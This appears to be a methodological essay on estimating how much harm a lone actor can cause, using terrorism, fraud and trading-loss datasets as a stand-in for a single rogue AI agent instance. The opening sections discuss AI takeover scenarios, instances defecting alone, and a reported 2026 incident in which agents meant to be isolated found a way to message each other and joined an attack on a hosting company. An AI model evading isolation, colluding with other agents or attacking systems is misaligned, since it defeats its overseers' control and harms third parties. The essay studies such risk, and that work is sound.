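# Building a Reference Class of Single-Actor Harm by Time and Resources

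## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

A reference class of single-actor harm is a collection of past cases in which one person caused or tried to cause serious harm, with a record of how long each person prepared and what resources he or she had. A single actor is one decision-maker who planned and carried out the act, even if others gave incidental help. The cases include violence by lone attackers, fraud and hidden trading losses, and attacks on computer systems, which scholars usually study separately. The collection is used to estimate numerically how much harm one actor can do in a given time with given means, a question that people mostly answer with anecdotes.

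People who study AI risk ask how much harm an AI agent could do with a given amount of time and resources. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps using software tools. There is little direct evidence about the harm such agents cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues noted in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that few realised harms could then be tied directly to AI systems. The record of harm by humans is much longer, and a lone human seems a fair stand-in for one AI agent, as a single decision-maker with limited time and money and no organisation to call on. The philosopher Toby Ord uses that record in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), where he describes how an AI might gather power and notes that human hackers and criminals have already done everything in the early part of his scenario.

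In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with a tiny fraction of its resources, and that a takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and he and his local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo argues that he did not cherry-pick his cases, since three such conquests from one corner of Europe in one period can hardly be coincidence, and the conquistadors had few failures. He may be right about the conquistadors (though a commander with several hundred soldiers is hardly a single actor). But "occasionally" is a claim about frequency, and supporting it requires a count of everyone who tried, including those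 who sank, starved or turned back.

The AI counterpart to a lone human is an agent instance, meaning one continuous run of an AI agent from start to end, with its own context (the text and notes the model is working from) and its own budget. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance in nearly the same way, as a running copy of the agent's software and model together with its particular state, memory and history. An instance is different from a model, which is a trained artifact that many instances share. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at the same time.

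Many copies of a model can run at once, but one may defect alone, so the harm a single run could do is worth estimating. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* observes that people who discuss rogue AI now tend to picture all the copies of a model turning together, whereas its author thinks it practically guaranteed that some individual instance will defect somewhere. A second post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, gives a reason the length of a run may matter. An AI that cared only about its reward in the current training episode would have to seize control within that episode or find some way of dealing with the instances in other episodes.

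An estimate restricted to one run, however, does not carry over to many instances working together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

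### The target probability

A reference class is the set of past cases from which one takes the probability for a new case. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of an individual future event, "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference ..." (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026)). *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the familiar example of life insurance. To forecast whether Alice will die within twelve months, a forecaster picks a group she belongs to, such as 65-year-old women with a history of high blood pressure, and reports the share of that group who died within twelve months. Alice also belongs to many other groups with different shares, and people can reasonably disagree about which to use.

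Planners of large projects already use this method. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), traces it to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution without trying to predict the specific events that will affect it. For harmful acts, the method has another advantage, because forecasters can state how often attacks of a given kind have done a given amount of damage without describing how an attack would unfold.

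The probability to estimate is

P(H ≥ h | A, T ≤ t, R = r)

or in words, the probability that harm reaches at least h, given an attempt, at most t of preparation, and resource level r. The vertical bar means "given", and everything to the right of it selects the reference class.

H is the harm in a case, measured in a fixed unit such as deaths or dollars, and h is the threshold that the person asking cares about. A is an attempt, meaning an act for which someone began concrete preparation, whether it succeeded, failed or was stopped by police. T is preparation time, the calendar time from the first act of preparation to the start of the harmful act, and t is its upper limit. R is the resource level, which covers the actor's money, skill, equipment and access. Access is what a position allows someone to do, such as trade up to a set limit or use an administrator's account. A researcher records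 these four resources separately, so r is a short list of values. The invented cases below reduce it to two levels: "low" for an actor with personal savings and no special access, and "high" for one who also holds a trusted position inside the target organisation.

| Case | Resource level | Preparation time | Outcome | Harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 2 days | stopped | 0 |
| 2 | low | 5 days | failed | 0 |
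| 3 | low | 12 days | succeeded | 0.1 |
| 4 | low | 20 days | succeeded | 2 |
| 5 | low | 28 days | stopped | 0 |
| 6 | low | 60 days | failed | 0 |
| 7 | low | 150 days | succeeded | 0.3 |
| 8 | high | 6 days | succeeded | 0.4 |
| 9 | high | 25 days | succeeded | 3 |
| 10 | high | 90 days | succeeded | 1.5 |
| 11 | high | 200 days | stopped | 0 |
| 12 | high | 400 days | succeeded | 90 |

If h is $1 million, t is 30 days and r is low, cases 1 to 5 qualify. Only case 4 reaches the threshold, so the estimate is one in five. If r is high instead, only cases 8 and 9 qualify and the estimate is one in two, but two cases are far too few to support any conclusion. If the researcher had drawn the low-resource cases from newspaper stories about successful crimes, cases 1, 2 and 5 would be missing, and the low-resource estimate would rise from one in five to one in two solely because of how the cases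 were selected.

If the limit for low-resource actors rises from 30 days to 180, the class gains cases 6 and 7, neither of which reaches $1 million, and the estimate falls to one in seven. It falls even though an actor with more time can always do whatever an actor with less time could. This is possible because the fraction describes the people who happened to prepare for that long, who may have been more ambitious than the others, or only more hesitant. It does not measure how much extra days would have helped any one of them. The condition "at most t" also puts a two-day improviser in the same class as someone who used nearly the whole month, so a researcher interested in an agent that will use its entire time budget may want a narrower band of times, which would leave fewer cases.

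### How often, how likely, how large

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to finish, and how much harm results if it does. Older work on terrorism divides risk into roughly the same three terms. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports from the Combating Terrorism Center, finds that the literature mostly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

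The target probability contains the second and third and leaves out the first. If failed attempts do no harm, then for any h above zero it breaks into two factors:

P(H ≥ h | attempt) = P(success | attempt) × P(H ≥ h | success)

The chance that someone dies depends heavily on whether it is counted from the plot or from the attack. In a dataset of 58 attacks and alleged plots, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted 23 successful attacks, meaning that the alleged perpetrator deployed a weapon, whatever the result. Of those 23, 11 injured someone and 7 killed someone. The chance of at least one death was therefore 30% (7 in 23) once an attack took place, and 12% (7 in 58) counting from the plot. Cengiz and Karademir, in HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, studied 923 attacks by lone actors between 2010 and 2024 and found that about 28% killed at least one person. This is close to ISD's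 30%, which makes sense because their dataset covers people who carried out attacks and leaves out plots that ended earlier. The two datasets follow different rules, and ISD warns that its sample is small, so the closeness may be luck. Still, 28% is probably much too high as an estimate of the chance that a plot ends in death.

Frequency matters when the question is about a year or a whole society rather than one attempt. If p is the target probability, n is the number of attempts in a year, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one reaches h is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 0.5% with five attempts a year and about 39% with 500. Murray and colleagues aim for statements of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage." Those probabilities depend on the number of attempts, so they can be compared with a target probability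 only after adjusting for that number.

AI could change all three terms, and by different amounts. The companion paper on computer attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separates these effects into "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that an attack succeeds) and "target uplift" (larger and better-defended victims). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes an argument that combines two of the terms. He argues that the same person seldom has both the wish to kill many people and the skill to do it, and that AI may change this by giving a specialist's skill to people who have only the wish. If he is right, the success rate rises among the people who make attempts, and more people may try. He concedes that many of them may lack the patience for a process that takes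 months, which would reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate of an actor who persists.

### The worst case, the average case and the chance of a very large one

In the invented table, the worst case caused $90 million of harm. The average over all twelve cases is about $8.1 million, the median is $0.2 million, and a third of the cases reached $1 million. A person could quote any of these figures as "what a single actor can do".

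The worst case on record shows the most harm anyone has managed so far. It can only go up as the collection grows, and it doesn't reflect how many people tried. Multiplying the average harm per attempt by the number of attempts in a year gives the expected annual loss, which a department needs when it divides up a budget. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* accordingly recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. But few actual cases may be close to the average. The attacks that Cengiz and Karademir studied killed 1.018 people on average, but some 72% of them killed nobody, so the attacks that did kill must have averaged about 3.7 deaths. Someone worried about a disaster that a city or a bank could not absorb needs instead the target probability with h set very high, where the data are scarcest.

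How much the answers differ depends on whether the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. Human height does not have a heavy tail, and the tallest of 781 adults adds well under 1% to their combined height. In a hypothetical set of 781 harmful acts, each tenfold increase in cost is five times rarer: 625 acts cost $10,000 each, 125 cost $100,000, 25 cost $1 million, 5 cost $10 million, and one costs $100 million. The total is about $194 million, and more than half of it comes from the largest act. Four in five acts cost only $10,000, but the average is about $248,000. Without the largest act, the average would fall by about half, to about $120,000.

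The same example shows why the largest recorded act is not an upper limit. If the pattern continues for one more step, a collection of this size should contain an average of 0.2 acts costing $1 billion, or one for every five collections. Most researchers who gathered 781 cases would therefore find no billion-dollar act, but they would be wrong to conclude that one could not happen.

Clauset and Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), applied this kind of reasoning to 13,274 deadly terrorist events from 1968 to 2007, committed by organised groups as well as individuals. They estimated a roughly 11 to 35% chance of at least one event as deadly as the attacks of September 11, 2001 over the whole period, and concluded that the attacks were not a statistical outlier. Simply counting events of that size would not have given a probability,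 since the count was zero in 2000 and one in 2007. The estimated range is wide, even with more than thirteen thousand events, because almost all of them were small and the estimate depends on the few large ones and the shape of the curve fitted to them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which argues strongly for forecasting from past cases, acknowledges that the method may miss outcomes without precedent. To estimate the chance of harm larger than any case in the collection, a researcher has to make an assumption about how the tail of the distribution continues.

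## Deciding what counts as one actor, one event and one amount of harm

Real cases don't always fit the invented table, where every row held one actor, one event and one amount of harm. An attacker may have had a friend's help, struck several times over many years, or cost a bank a fortune without injuring anyone. A researcher should set the rules for such cases before collecting any, because someone who decides case by case will be tempted to include the striking ones.

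### The single actor

Terrorism scholars have argued for years over how to define a lone actor. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder reviewed 109 sources in *Lone-Actor Terrorism - A Systematic Literature Review* and found no commonly accepted definition. Some definitions require that the attacker had no help, others allow one or two helpers, and a few allow a formal chain of command as long as one person carries out the attack.

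*A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) compares two men whom analysts have used as examples of lone offenders. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", chose his own targets, did all his own preparation and, as far as anyone knows, did not communicate with other militants. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to destroy an airliner in December 2009, had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, used a device that others had built, and reportedly told the police that al-Qaeda had directed him. A probability drawn from a class that contains both men would be hard to interpret.

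Borum and his co-authors suggest placing each case on three scales instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Loneness measures how far the offender initiated, planned, prepared and executed the attack without direct assistance. Direction measures how far someone else told the offender whether to attack, whom to attack or what means to use. Motivation runs from personal motives such as revenge to a clear political, social or ideological grievance. Within loneness, they distinguish contact with other extremists from support, and material support (such as money, training, equipment and lodging) from expressive support (such as agreement and encouragement). They expect mixed cases to be the norm.

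For estimating harm, whether someone else directed the actor matters most, because a person who carries out another's plan is not the decision-maker. Material support also matters because it is part of the actor's resources. Motivation is worth recording but is a poor criterion for inclusion, since a class that includes fraud and hidden trading losses can't sensibly require an ideological motive.

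McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025), in *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, scored offenders on their ties to extremists. Their database, built at the US research organisation CNA, covers 319 adults who carried out attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. The score uses 20 of its 217 variables, chosen because they bear on those ties. On the first, an offender gets zero points for acting alone, two for having a single co-offender and three for having several. Training or resources from a group add three points, a radicalised friend or relative adds two, and claiming inspiration from an earlier attack adds one. Few offenders scored zero, none scored above 25, and most fell in between, whereas the scores should have bunched at the two ends if lone and group terrorists were separate kinds of people.

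The score, however, measures affiliation, which is only loosely related to help. An offender with one accomplice and some training from a group scores five. So does an offender who had no help but has a radicalised cousin, first heard of the ideology from a friend and admired a previous attacker, though only this second offender is a single actor. McBride and colleagues also filled in missing values with the most common answer, separately for lethal and non-lethal offenders, which may create some of the association they report between low affiliation and lethality.

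The size of that association depends heavily on whether one case, the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, is included. The least affiliated quarter of offenders killed or injured an average of 15.4 people each, compared with 0.74 for the most affiliated quarter. The shooting accounts for 927 casualties, and without it the average for the least affiliated quarter drops to about 3.9, still above the 2.3 of the next quarter. Investigators never established the gunman's motive, and McBride and colleagues acknowledge continuing doubt about whether the attack was terrorism. They kept it because it met the criteria of the database from which they drew their attacks. A researcher who required a proven ideological motive would have excluded it and reported a much lower average.

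Even people whom scholars agree to call lone actors often had contact with other extremists, and some had help. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) examined 55 such cases from Europe and North America, leaving out pairs and trios and favouring cases with plenty of information about the preparation. Of these lone actors, 62% had contact with clearly radical, extremist or terrorist individuals. Others helped 16% with planning and 29% with preparation. These shares may be too low, since the sources had no information about planning help in 11% of cases or about preparation help in 7%. Someone else pressed or guided the person to carry out an attack in only two cases.

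A rule that the decision must have been the actor's own would therefore keep 53 of the 55. A rule that excluded everyone with radical contacts would keep 16 to 21, because it is not known whether the actor had such contacts in five cases. The stricter rule might also distort the result, because the most isolated attackers are not typical. Schuurman and colleagues describe Kaczynski and the Norwegian attacker Anders Breivik as exceptional in both their isolation and their capabilities.

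The looser rule seems better, provided the researcher records any help the person received. A case then qualifies if one person decided to act, made the plan and carried it out. The researcher mentions encouragement in the notes and counts money, training and equipment toward the resource level. A case is excluded if someone else chose the target or knowingly supplied something the attempt could not have gone ahead without. This rule includes Kaczynski and excludes Abdulmutallab. Some of the 29% who had help with preparation will be hard to classify, and it is simplest to run the estimate both with and without them.

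### Borrowed power

Whether people acted alone or under someone's direction doesn't show how much leverage they had. A head of state, an airline pilot, a bank trader and a programmer who writes a self-replicating program can each cause great harm without accomplices or instructions, but most of the force comes from an army, an aircraft, the bank's capital or other people's computers.

Under one rule that handles all four, the harm counts as the work of more than one person if anyone else had to knowingly choose to bring it about. If the actor relied only on machines, money, or people who did their ordinary jobs without knowing what they were contributing to, the act counts as one person's, and the researcher records what the actor relied on as access.

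A head of state who orders a war fails this test because thousands of officers and officials must knowingly decide to obey. The test applies to the act rather than the office, so a president who moved public money into a private account using only a signature that clerks had no reason to question would pass.

A pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner counts as a single actor because the airline and the passengers trusted the pilot but did not choose the crash. The resource level must still reflect the pilot's access to the aircraft, since hardly anyone outside the profession could have done the same.

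The trader counts as a single actor for a similar reason, since the colleagues who settle the trades and the lenders who fund the bank do not know that the positions are unauthorised. If a supervisor finds out and helps to hide the losses, there are two decision-makers from then on, and only the earlier losses are attributed to the trader alone. If the supervisor was merely careless, the trader still counts as a single actor.

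A self-spreading program is copied by the machines it reaches without any choice by their owners, so its author counts as a single actor. That author may well have a low resource level, which makes such cases especially informative about what a poorly equipped actor can do. One difficulty is that other people may alter the program and release it again, in which case the harm from the new version is attributed to them.

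The rule's weak point is the word "knowing". Subordinates may half suspect what they are part of, or obey because a leader has lied to them, and two researchers could fairly disagree about such cases. The class also omits wartime leaders, and with them the greatest harms that individuals have ever set in motion, because it is meant to represent an actor with no organisation to command. Estimating how much harm a person can do by persuading or commanding others requires a different class.

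### One act or a long campaign

Breivik killed 77 people on 22 July 2011, eight in Oslo and 69 at a youth camp on an island. A researcher could record this as one event with 77 deaths or as two events with eight and 69. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A dataset of events with more than 50 deaths would include this attack only if it were recorded as one event, because neither mosque alone had more than 50 deaths.

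Both men acted on a single plan within a single day, so it is natural to count one event. Kaczynski's case is harder because he carried out 16 attacks between 1978 and 1995, killing three people in all. If the whole campaign counts as one event, 100% of his events were deadly. If each attack counts as an event, three of 16 were deadly, or about 19%.

Preparation time ends when the harmful act starts, which is a reason to split his campaign into separate events. Merging it would set 17 years of harm against the preparation for the first attack alone, and that short preparation would appear to have caused far more harm than it did. A sensible default is to treat acts as one event when they follow from one plan without new preparation, and otherwise to give each act its own row. A shared label can link the rows so that readers can still add up the total harm each person caused.

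Fraud and hidden trading losses are harder to split into separate events. A trader who conceals a loss may make hundreds of further trades as part of the same deception, and the loss grows throughout. Such a case is best counted as one event, with an extra column for how long the harmful act itself lasted. Without that column, a fraud that took a week to set up and ran for ten years would appear to have taken only a week.

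### Deaths, injuries and money

Deaths are the easiest harm to count and mean the same thing in every country, but most cases have none. Only 64 of the 319 offenders in CNA's database killed anyone, and in a collection of frauds nearly every case would have a count of zero.

Injuries are more common than deaths, with 1,237 against 236 in the CNA database, but an injury count can treat a bruise the same as a lost limb. Adding injuries to deaths can also reverse a comparison. Offenders whom McBride and colleagues classed as incels or male supremacists killed an average of 4.4 people each, while those with no publicly known ideology killed 1.5. When injuries are included, the second group has the higher average, 22.8 against 11.0, because it includes the Las Vegas gunman.

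Money is the obvious unit for fraud, trading losses and most computer attacks, but measuring harm in money takes more rules than counting deaths. The researcher has to adjust for inflation and decide whether to subtract money the victims recovered and whether to count a company's lost business as well as its repair costs. Victims usually supply the figures and may have reasons to overstate or understate them.

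The three are best kept separate, because merging them into one number would mean putting a price on a death, and that price would decide how violence ranks against fraud. At $10 million a death, an attack that killed 49 people equals a fraud of $490 million, and at $25 million it equals one of more than $1.2 billion. US federal agencies use a figure of more than $10 million for each death avoided when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. But that figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and it is doubtful that it applies to a massacre. Readers of the merged distribution also could not tell how much of its tail was due to the chosen price rather than the cases.

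Legislators have avoided this problem by setting two thresholds joined by "or", as in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a risk counts as catastrophic if such a model could foreseeably contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Only the numerical thresholds can be applied to a record of human cases. The law doesn't define "single incident", so it doesn't settle whether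 the attacks on Christchurch's two mosques count as one incident or two.

The exact numbers are a matter of choice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised the threshold in New York's original RAISE Act as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion. The same summary leaves serious injuries out of California's definition, so it may have left them out of New York's too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York then amended the act to adopt California's figures. Reading an exchange rate into these laws would equate $1 billion with 100 people in the first version and 50 in the amended one.

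Small differences in wording can change whether an attack counts. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people and wounded 53. The attack falls short of a threshold of more than 50 deaths, but it meets California's numerical test if at least two of the wounded had serious injuries.

The "or" form works well for a reference class. The condition H ≥ h becomes "more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion lost", which can be checked without putting a dollar value on deaths and injuries. An average over all cases would still need that value, so it is better to give separate averages for deaths, injuries and money. Very few single actors will ever have caused $1 billion in losses, so it also helps to report lower thresholds, such as one death or $1 million, where there are enough cases to count.

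### One case in many classes

Each of these choices produces a different class, and each class may give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the forecast of Alice's death was a simple case of it. It is an old difficulty for accounts that define probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main accounts face it as well, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He argues that if such an account tells people how evidence should guide their beliefs, it runs into its own version of the problem, and if it gives no such guidance, it leaves unclear why anyone should act on probabilities.

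Hájek divides the reference class problem into a metaphysical part and an epistemological part. The metaphysical part asks what the probability of an event really is. Hájek thinks this question disappears once people accept that probability is always conditional, so harm has one probability given one class and may have another given a different class, with no further fact about *the* probability. The target probability is already conditional, with its conditions written after the vertical bar. The epistemological part asks which condition a person should rely on when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that this question remains.

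The man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 is hard to classify by ideology. McBride and colleagues note that he expressed views from five ideologies, although his attack reflected only his hostility to Hispanic immigrants. They coded both what offenders believed and which ideology their attacks reflected, so each ideology has two averages.

| Ideology | Offenders who held it | Average deaths | Offenders whose attack reflected it | Average deaths |
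|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-government | 104 | 0.8 | 84 | 0.3 |
| White identity | 85 | 1.4 | 63 | 1.3 |
| Anti-immigrant | 50 | 1.7 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Environmental or animal rights | 39 | 0.6 | 37 | 0.0 |
| Anti-LGBTQ+ | 17 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.4 |

Using only the averages by belief, a forecaster asked in advance how many people he was likely to kill could have defended any answer from 0.6 to 3.6. The data also include his own attack. The 39 environmental extremists killed an average of 0.6 people each, or about 23 in total, so his attack probably accounts for nearly all of those deaths, and without it the average for that class would be close to zero. A forecaster should always remove the case in question from the class before computing anything.

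Narrower classes resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer cases, so choosing the narrowest class that fits does not help either. The average of 0.4 in the last row, for example, is based on five people. There is no general formula for the best balance between similarity and number of cases.

A practical solution is to report estimates for several reference classes, chosen before seeing the results so that the results can't influence the choice, with the number of cases beside each estimate. One class might include only actors who had no help, another might include those with incidental help, and a third might exclude anyone with privileged access. If the estimates are close, the choice of class makes little difference to the decision. If they range from 1% to 20%, the range should be reported, because a single figure from the middle would not show how much the estimate depends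 on the class. Classes drawn from one database also share its faults, and McBride and colleagues warn that theirs cannot support predictive modelling at all, partly because there is much less public information about attacks that drew little attention.

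## Finding cases, including the failures

Nobody keeps a complete register of harm by single actors, so a researcher must draw cases from lists that others compiled for their own purposes. Each list, with its inclusion rules, is a sampling frame. The rules matter as much as the number of cases because they largely determine how many failures the list contains.

### Lists of violent attacks

The broadest source of violent cases is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). Its rules appear in the *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. Other sources cover only lone actors. Cengiz and Karademir described theirs in HSToday. *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) aims to cover every known American case since 1940. *Lone Offender* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) summarises a report by the FBI's behavioural analysts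 on 52 attackers. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examines 119 lone-actor terrorists, and *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, including Gill, 2020) uses a related set of 125. *Lone-Actor Terrorism Analysis Paper* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers plots as well as attacks in thirty European countries.

| Frame | Period | Size | Rule for inclusion | What it leaves out |
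|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTD (START) | 1970 to June 2020, without 1993 | over 200,000 attacks worldwide | intentional violence or threat by a non-state group or person, usually for a political, economic, religious or social goal | plots that ended before the attacker set out; crimes purely for profit |
| Cengiz and Karademir (HSToday) | 2010 to 2024 | 923 attacks in 64 countries | attacker had a terrorist ideology but no orders from, or formal ties to, a terrorist organisation | plots; attacks without a clear ideology |
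| Hamm and Spaaij | 1940 to 2013 | 98 cases in the US | political violence by someone outside any group and without outside direction | non-political violence |
| FBI (U.S. Department of Justice) | 1972 to 2015 | 52 attackers in the US | attacker was the main planner and main actor, with an ideological goal | plots; cases with missing information or still open |
| Clemmow and colleagues | 1990 to 2015 | 125 people in the US, Europe and Australia | planned or carried out an ideological attack alone, and was convicted or died in the attempt | people who escaped for good or won acquittal |
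| Ellis and colleagues | 2000 to 2014 | 98 plots in 30 European countries | one to three people, with no direct support or direction | plots that never became public |

Cengiz and Karademir's dataset has the most lone-actor attacks, but about half took place in Israel and Palestine. Attackers there were more likely than elsewhere to be killed or wounded, or to escape, so conditions differ. A researcher interested in other countries should repeat the estimate without that half, which leaves roughly 460 attacks.

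According to HSToday's account of the study, the FBI's analysts left out some cases that lacked information and others that investigators or courts had not finished with. This is partly why the list is short. Of the 52 attacks that remained, 33 (63%) killed someone, more than twice the share in Cengiz and Karademir's data. Deadly attacks usually lead to longer investigations and more news coverage, so requiring complete information probably raises their share of the list.

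The rule that Clemmow and colleagues used, which requires a conviction or a death, creates a different problem because it excludes attackers who were never caught. Attackers escaped in about a fifth of the incidents for which Cengiz and Karademir had an outcome. Police presumably caught some of them later, but the rest may have been unusually capable.

The GTD is much larger than any of the others, but most of its attacks were carried out by groups or by unidentified perpetrators. McBride and colleagues started with 599 GTD attacks when they built their database of American offenders. They could not find a perpetrator for 237 of them (40%), and nobody knows how many of those 237 were by single actors. The GTD has also changed its methods several times. Recorded attacks rose sharply in 2012, partly because START had begun using software to find relevant news articles. The records for 1993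 were lost before START took over the data, and *Introducing the 1993 Terrorism and Political Violence Dataset* (Acosta and Ramos, 2017) offers a replacement. Collection stopped after START lost its funding (START, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

All the lone-actor frames in the table require an ideological or political goal, but the reference class does not. *Lone Offender Terrorists and Mass Murderers in the United States* (Horgan and Gill, 2020) partly fills this gap by covering 71 lone-actor terrorists and 115 solo mass murderers without an ideological motive, all active between 1990 and 2013. Mass murderers have by definition killed several people, so the second group includes only successful attacks. Adding it without also finding people who planned a massacre and failed would make non-ideological attackers look far more effective than they are.

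The best way to combine frames is to find a place and period that several of them cover. Five frames cover the United States from 1990 to 2013: the GTD (apart from 1993), Hamm and Spaaij, the FBI, Clemmow and colleagues, and Horgan and Gill. If a US case from those years is in one frame but missing from the other four, a researcher can ask why, whereas a case from another place or period may be missing only because the other frames don't cover it.

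### Attempts that failed

Every attempt belongs in the denominator of the target probability, including those that police stopped or the actor gave up. The European data show how much the answer changes without them. Ellis and colleagues found 98 plots, of which 72 became attacks. They report that 76% of the plots killed nobody, so about 24 killed someone. The last row of the table adds 50 hypothetical plots that the actors abandoned without anyone noticing.

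| Cases that the researcher collects | Number | Killed someone | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly attacks only | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| All attacks | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| All known plots | 98 | 24 | 24% |
| Known plots and 50 unknown ones (invented) | 148 | 24 | 16% |

The number of deadly attacks is the same in every row, so the rate in the first row is about four times the rate in the third only because the denominator is smaller. A single-actor class would drop the 19 of 98 plots that involved pairs or trios. This should not change the comparison between plots and attacks much, since 76% of the plots by one person (60 of 79) became attacks, compared with 73% of all plots.

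Leaving out failures can also hide the effect of resources. Ellis and colleagues found that the authorities prevented 18% of the attacks planned by people with military training or experience, but 36% of those planned by people without it. If 100 people from each group planned attacks, a list of completed attacks would contain 82 from the first group and 64 from the second, and a reader of the list could not tell that the untrained had been stopped twice as often. They warn that their data do not support firm conclusions about training, but the same distortion would affect any resource that helps people get as far as an attack.

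Datasets differ in which failures they include. The GTD includes failed attacks only if the attacker was "out the door", on the way to carry out the act. It would include someone arrested a street away from the target, but not someone arrested at home after months of preparation. The definition of an attempt used here counts both. To find cases like the arrest at home, a researcher needs lists that include plots, such as those of Ellis, Clemmow, and Hamm and Spaaij. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) also counts people who only planned or prepared an attack. Schuurman and Carthy deliberately looked for cases that had received little attention, many with few casualties or outside English-speaking countries. However, their sample has only 45 lone actors, and it comes from a dataset built to study how extremists who used terrorist violence differ from those who did not.

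Abandoned attempts are the hardest to find. Hamm and Spaaij mention at least 34 threats or aborted attacks by their lone actors before September 2001, alongside 171 attacks, but that total doesn't separate threats from real preparations, and it covers only people who were already on their list for something else. Someone who prepared for a month, lost interest and told nobody won't appear in any dataset. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) found that nobody had attempted a comprehensive list even of foiled plots in the unclassified literature. Any success rate calculated from these sources is therefore likely to be too high.

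Police stings push the rate the other way. In a sting, undercover agents or informants pose as accomplices, and the attack they help plan is never going to happen. Fifteen of Hamm and Spaaij's 60 cases after September 2001 were stings. Hamm and Spaaij kept these cases in the database but left them out of the analysis because more than one person was involved. That seems right for a single-actor class too, because the agents often supply something the plot needed to go ahead. Some sting targets might have acted alone if no agent had approached them, so running the estimate with the stings included is a useful check.

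### Trading losses, frauds and malware

For nonviolent harm, the main lists exist to help banks manage risk, companies catch thieves or security firms recognise malicious software. They are not organised by the number of people responsible, and they include few failed attempts.

Banks hold the fullest records of hidden trading losses. International banking rules have a category for losses from internal fraud, which includes positions that employees deliberately conceal or misprice. Many banks pool their records through ORX, an industry association that collects losses of €20,000 or more, but it anonymises the data and shares them only with members. The public lists mostly contain losses of $100 million or more, and they mix secret trading with bets that managers had approved. There appears to be no systematic public list of losses caused by one employee acting in secret. A researcher would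 have to build one from regulators' notices, court judgments and official inquiries, covering a fixed period and set of countries, with a minimum loss low enough to include obscure cases.

Even a complete list of losses would miss most of the failures. If a supervisor closes a trader's concealed position on the second day, the bank may lose almost nothing, and if a trader's gamble pays off, the bank loses nothing. Both traders took the same first steps as those who ruined their employers. Regulators' disciplinary records are a better place to find such cases, since a regulator can punish unauthorised trading whether or not it lost money.

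Fraud has better coverage. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners publishes a *Report to the Nations* every two years, and recent editions cover about 2,000 cases or more. It gives the losses, how long the frauds lasted and how many people took part, so it can separate frauds by one person from the rest. But it covers only frauds people commit against the organisations they work for, which leaves out most schemes that target investors. For several editions, the association also asked each examiner for the largest recent case they had investigated, which would make typical losses look larger than they are.

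Court data include smaller frauds. The United States Sentencing Commission releases yearly files on people sentenced in federal courts, and these generally record a loss for fraud cases. The sentencing guidelines define loss as the greater of what the victims lost and what the offender intended them to lose, so a failed fraud can appear with a loss of millions of dollars even if nobody lost anything. The files are therefore useful for finding failed attempts, but the researcher has to look up the actual harm elsewhere.

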